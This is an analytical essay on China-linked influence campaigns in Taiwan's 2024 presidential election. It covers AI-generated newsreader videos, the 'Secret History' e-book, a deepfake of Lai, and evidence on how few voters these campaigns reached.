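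Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) attributed 41,733 of some 2.2 million comments, or 1.87%, to coordinated "troll" accounts in the week from 30 December to 6 January. The share was 7% on Lai's Facebook page and 21% on Tsai's. But the report did not link these accounts to Spamouflage, and the group that shared the most links that autumn mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. The percentages also measure comments posted, not how many people read them.

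### The *Secret History* campaign

The best-measured comparable campaign centred on *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an e-book that appeared in December 2023 under the pseudonym Lin Leshu. Spamouflage ran the campaign in the last two weeks before the vote. According to Ferenczy and Lau, the book was about 100,000 words long and mixed facts with political rumours, including a claim that Tsai had gained power through sexual promiscuity. The text contained errors typical of converting simplified characters into traditional ones.

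On 2 January, accounts linked to Spamouflage began flooding X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about the book. They also sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators, apparently hoping one of them would publicize it. ASPI then counted at least 490 videos on YouTube between 4 January and 10 January, when YouTube suspended all the channels that had posted them. Taiwan AI Labs found that most of these channels were created between 5 and 8 January and had posted nothing else.

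In many of the videos an AI-generated newsreader presented the book's claims, in Cantonese as well as Mandarin. The makers used several commercial tools:

- CapCut was the one that both ASPI and Ferenczy and Lau identified.
- At least one video appeared to use a talking portrait from D-ID, an American company, that was available only to paying subscribers.
- Another seemed to come from Weta365, an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi, whose website showed Chinese police using it for training videos.

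Butler writes that some presenters looked realistic at first glance, while others were plainly computer animations. The voices were robotic, and the awkward phrasing suggested machine translation. The network also commented on real users' videos, linking to its own videos and to the book.

Very few people seem to have watched the videos. Google found practically no organic engagement, and Butler adds that Taiwanese press coverage remarked on the low view counts. Press coverage may have reached more people than the videos did. Daily Maverick in South Africa, for example, ran a Bloomberg story about them, *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024).

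Hung and colleagues write that the *Secret History* spread rapidly among the public, but they worked from news stories and fact-checkers' reports. Their examples show how many sites carried the material, and hardly anyone may have read it there. Ferenczy and Lau report more than 27,000 downloads of the e-book, which is stronger evidence that it reached people. Those downloads could include journalists, researchers, readers outside Taiwan and the network's own accounts, but some were probably by curious voters. Even if every download had been by a different voter who then switched from Lai to Hou, Lai would have kept most of his lead of roughly 900,000 votes.

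The same network ran this campaign in the same election. The campaign took more effort than making a daily picture, but it found almost no real audience on the platform with the best data. The best guess is that the memes had a small audience too. This is uncertain, partly because people can read a picture in a second and easily forward it in a private chat, where outside researchers can't count it.

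### Rumours about Lai that did circulate

Some corruption stories about Lai did spread. Brookings, citing the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG), reports that rumours that he was involved in corruption cases and that he had an illegitimate child were among the five people checked most on Cofacts ten days before the vote.

This ranking doesn't measure the memes. Cofacts users submit messages they doubt, so it reflects how often people checked a rumour, and someone who believed it at once would have had no reason to ask. Brookings also doesn't say which corruption cases people were checking. Besides the infrastructure programme, these could have included the alleged arms deal and a long-running dispute over illegal construction at Lai's family home. Taiwan AI Labs found that dispute among the topics troll groups shared most between September and December. People could also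 have heard any of these stories from Taiwanese politicians or television.

The Taiwan FactCheck Center also used Cofacts data for its weekly list of rumours. *【2024/1/1-2024/1/7】闢謠TOP10* (2024) singled out political material that was mostly supposed leaks, such as recordings and gossip about lovers and children, along with statements falsely attributed to business groups and academics. This is some evidence that voters were paying more attention to scandal than to public works.

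Claims of vote-rigging spread much further. *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察* (Chiu (邱), Li (李) and colleagues, 2025), a review by Taiwan FactCheck Center staff, describes a compilation of 28 clips, supposedly showing fraud, that passed a million views after the vote. The Center traced 16 of the clips to particular polling stations. Two showed the ordinary base plate of a ballot box, described in the video as a hidden compartment, and the other 14 showed counting mistakes that polling staff or observers had corrected. German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation* also reports that some fraud videos drew millions of views. Unlike Spamouflage's AI presenters, the fraud claims had the advantage of real footage from Taiwanese polling stations and of Taiwanese influencers who passed them on.

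### Whether it changed votes

Lai's victory shows at most that the campaign did not stop him from winning. Because his opponents split their vote, he could have lost several hundred thousand votes to the campaign and still won. A defeat would not have proved that the campaign worked either, since most voters had ordinary reasons to choose someone else.

ASPI's analysts judged that Chinese operations probably had a minimal impact, mostly thanks to Taiwan's civil society, but acknowledged that effectiveness was difficult to assess. They took Lai's win as a sign that Beijing had failed to swing the vote. They thought Chinese amplification might have contributed to the DPP's loss of its parliamentary majority, but that discontent over domestic policy and the cost of living was a more likely cause. Spamouflage accounts harassed the DPP legislator Lin Ching-yi with sexist abuse, and she lost to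 a KMT challenger, but ASPI did not claim that the abuse caused her defeat.

Doublethink Lab's researchers take a less reassuring view. At the launch of their preliminary findings, they told Taiwan News and other reporters that they found it hard to separate real public opinion from manipulation, which left the question of influence open. Their research lead later argued in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* (Niven, 2024) that a single election is the wrong test. According to Niven, Beijing aims to establish "deep narratives", broad beliefs that build up from a steady supply of small stories. A voter who keeps seeing reports of theft may come to think the government is corrupt by nature, even after forgetting the individual reports.

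Doublethink Lab polled a representative sample of Taiwanese voters. Clear majorities of KMT and TPP supporters agreed that the government favoured certain companies and gave the public contaminated eggs and substandard vaccines. Among people who said they had switched from the DPP to one of those parties, the most commonly named issue was a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had put dangerous Taiwanese-made vaccines into circulation. People who believed that theory also tended to be much less satisfied with Taiwan's democracy (a correlation of -0.62).

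This poll is the best evidence that stories about DPP corruption mattered to voters, but it is weak evidence that China changed their minds. KMT politicians were making similar complaints about vaccines, so a voter could have picked up the belief without seeing any Chinese content. People who had already turned against the DPP may also have found the story easier to believe, and a more respectable reason to give for switching. Niven doesn't say how many switchers the poll included. He dates it to before the election, but respondents said how they had voted, so at least some of them must have answered afterwards. The story was also about vaccines, not infrastructure.

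Another problem with applying the cumulative argument to Spamouflage is that a series of small stories can build up a belief only in people who see them. Niven writes that Beijing increasingly lets Taiwanese allies start a story and then amplifies it, so the story has a local audience from the start. But Microsoft mentions no Taiwanese politician or influencer who shared the countdown. Hung and colleagues also think false information has little influence in the short term and more in the long term, but they relied on second-hand reports and did not measure opinion.

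The closest thing to a direct test of an AI fake is a study by the political scientist Austin Wang, summarised in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025). It examined an altered version of Lai's campaign video *On the Road*, which accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok released simultaneously on 9 January. The fake used synthetic speech and lip movements to make Lai appear to admit to having an illegitimate child. Hundreds of Facebook accounts and groups shared it. Wang found no significant effect on public opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's rivals rated him lower afterwards.

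Judging by its summary, the study compared opinion before and after the video's release rather than running an experiment in which only some people saw it. The drop in opinion of Lai is hard to attribute to the video, because the forged DNA test was spreading in the same days and mainstream Taiwanese media were covering the rumour. The people whose opinion of Lai fell already preferred someone else, so AI fakes may have deepened hostility to him without losing him many votes.

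### Why the audience was small

Poor localisation is the explanation that fits Spamouflage best. The memes used the wrong script for Taiwan, and the *Secret History* had conversion errors and stilted narration. But the script alone can't have been decisive, because the altered video of Lai also contained many simplified characters and still spread through Facebook groups. Viewers didn't reject content just for being AI-generated, either. In late 2023 ASPI found a separate China-based network of YouTube channels whose AI-voiced videos, on themes such as China winning the technology war with America, had drawn nearly 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Spamouflage's trouble seems to have been that its accounts had no followers and its material gave people little reason to watch.

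Removals also helped limit the campaign's reach, at least on YouTube, which took down the *Secret History* channels within about a week and acted quickly against the fake Gou audio. Google's figures can't show how much difference this made, since a video may have few views because few people wanted to watch it or because it was online only briefly. X was laxer, and ASPI found that it had suspended only one in seven of the accounts Meta had listed from another Chinese network. If removals were the main obstacle, Spamouflage should have done better on X, and Mandiant did find most of the network's limited organic engagement there. But that engagement went to accounts with better disguises, which may explain it instead of X's laxer enforcement.

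Fact-checking probably limited belief more than reach, because fact-checkers usually start work after a rumour has found an audience. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published more than thirty reports on the vote-rigging claims, for example, and Li, in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud*, credits their quick decline to a transparent count and prompt responses from civil society, government and most news outlets. By then the claims had already found an audience. The Center warned in its January list that denying gossip can even backfire by giving it more publicity. The fact-checkers also did not claim to have stopped the AI videos. Chen (陳) judged from the Center's monitoring that the videos had little influence, but thought the method of mass production and fake accounts worth watching.

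The law is the least convincing explanation. In June 2023 Taiwan's parliament introduced penalties of up to seven years in prison for making or spreading deepfake audio and video intended to influence an election. The memes were pictures, so they may not have been covered by the amendments as Hung and colleagues describe them. Taiwanese police also could not arrest operators in mainland China, and Li notes that investigators would struggle to find the people responsible, let alone prove their intent. The authorities could act inside Taiwan, and before the vote they reported 77 cases of alleged election interference involving 157 people. Those cases included paid trips to China and manipulated polls as well as AI fakes. The threat of prosecution may have made some Taiwanese users more reluctant to share a deepfake, but it can't explain why Spamouflage's own channels had no subscribers.

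### Microsoft's forecast since 2024

Microsoft expected China to keep experimenting with AI memes, videos and audio, and wrote that this "may prove effective down the line". China has continued to use AI to help produce misinformation, according to Taiwan's National Security Bureau. In the first three months of 2025, the Bureau counted 510,000 controversial messages and 3,600 abnormal accounts, most of them from China, the Taipei Times reported.

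ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* describes how Hau Lung-bin, a candidate for KMT chair later that year, blamed "overseas" accounts for AI-made posts. He cited a Bureau report of more than 1,000 videos on the Chinese version of TikTok and over 20 YouTube accounts, at least half of them posting from outside Taiwan. This was a change for the KMT, whose politicians had previously disputed such claims when the DPP made them.

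These numbers count posts and accounts, so they don't test the second part of the forecast. Evidence about audiences is thinner. In July 2025, fake videos of Tsai endorsing a major recall vote drew thousands of interactions, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025), an automated summary of press reports. That is more than most Spamouflage videos drew, but the summary describes the link to China only as possible. TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy* reports that the fact-checking group FactLink, which studied AI content around the recall votes, warned that such content could be harder to debunk than ordinary disinformation and more dangerous to democracy. This warning is about risk and doesn't measure how many votes changed.

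AI pictures can become part of Taiwanese politics when local people take them up. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan's 2024 Protests* (2026) describes research on the Bluebird protests, which began in May 2024 against a bill expanding parliament's powers. People on opposing sides used animal imagery and puns, and the researcher Chang warned that AI tools make it easy to produce "cute" pictures that dehumanise opponents. Dartmouth does not attribute the cartoons to China. They drew on a knowledge of Mandarin wordplay and local nicknames that was apparently missing from the countdown memes.

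Chinese operators may be getting better at reaching real voters. Doublethink Lab analysed leaked files from the Chinese data company GoLaxy, also known as Zhongke Tianji. An analyst told TaiwanPlus that the company had built an AI system to follow political trends, choose targets and spread content through fake accounts, with a focus on Taiwan. OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025) summarises reports that the company's personas were aimed at the elections of 2026 and 2028. Such a system could fix the weaknesses that left Spamouflage's posts circulating among its own accounts, but the company's plans are not evidence that real voters paid attention.

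The 2026 disclosures have the same limitation. The operators Meta exposed in March tried harder than Spamouflage to look local and reach strangers, but neither their advertising budget nor the number of accounts Taiwan flagged in November, the month of its local elections, shows how many voters paid attention. Only days after the 2026 vote, it is too early for a comparable judgement. Google's engagement findings and Doublethink Lab's poll appeared about five months after the 2024 election, and Wang's study took longer.
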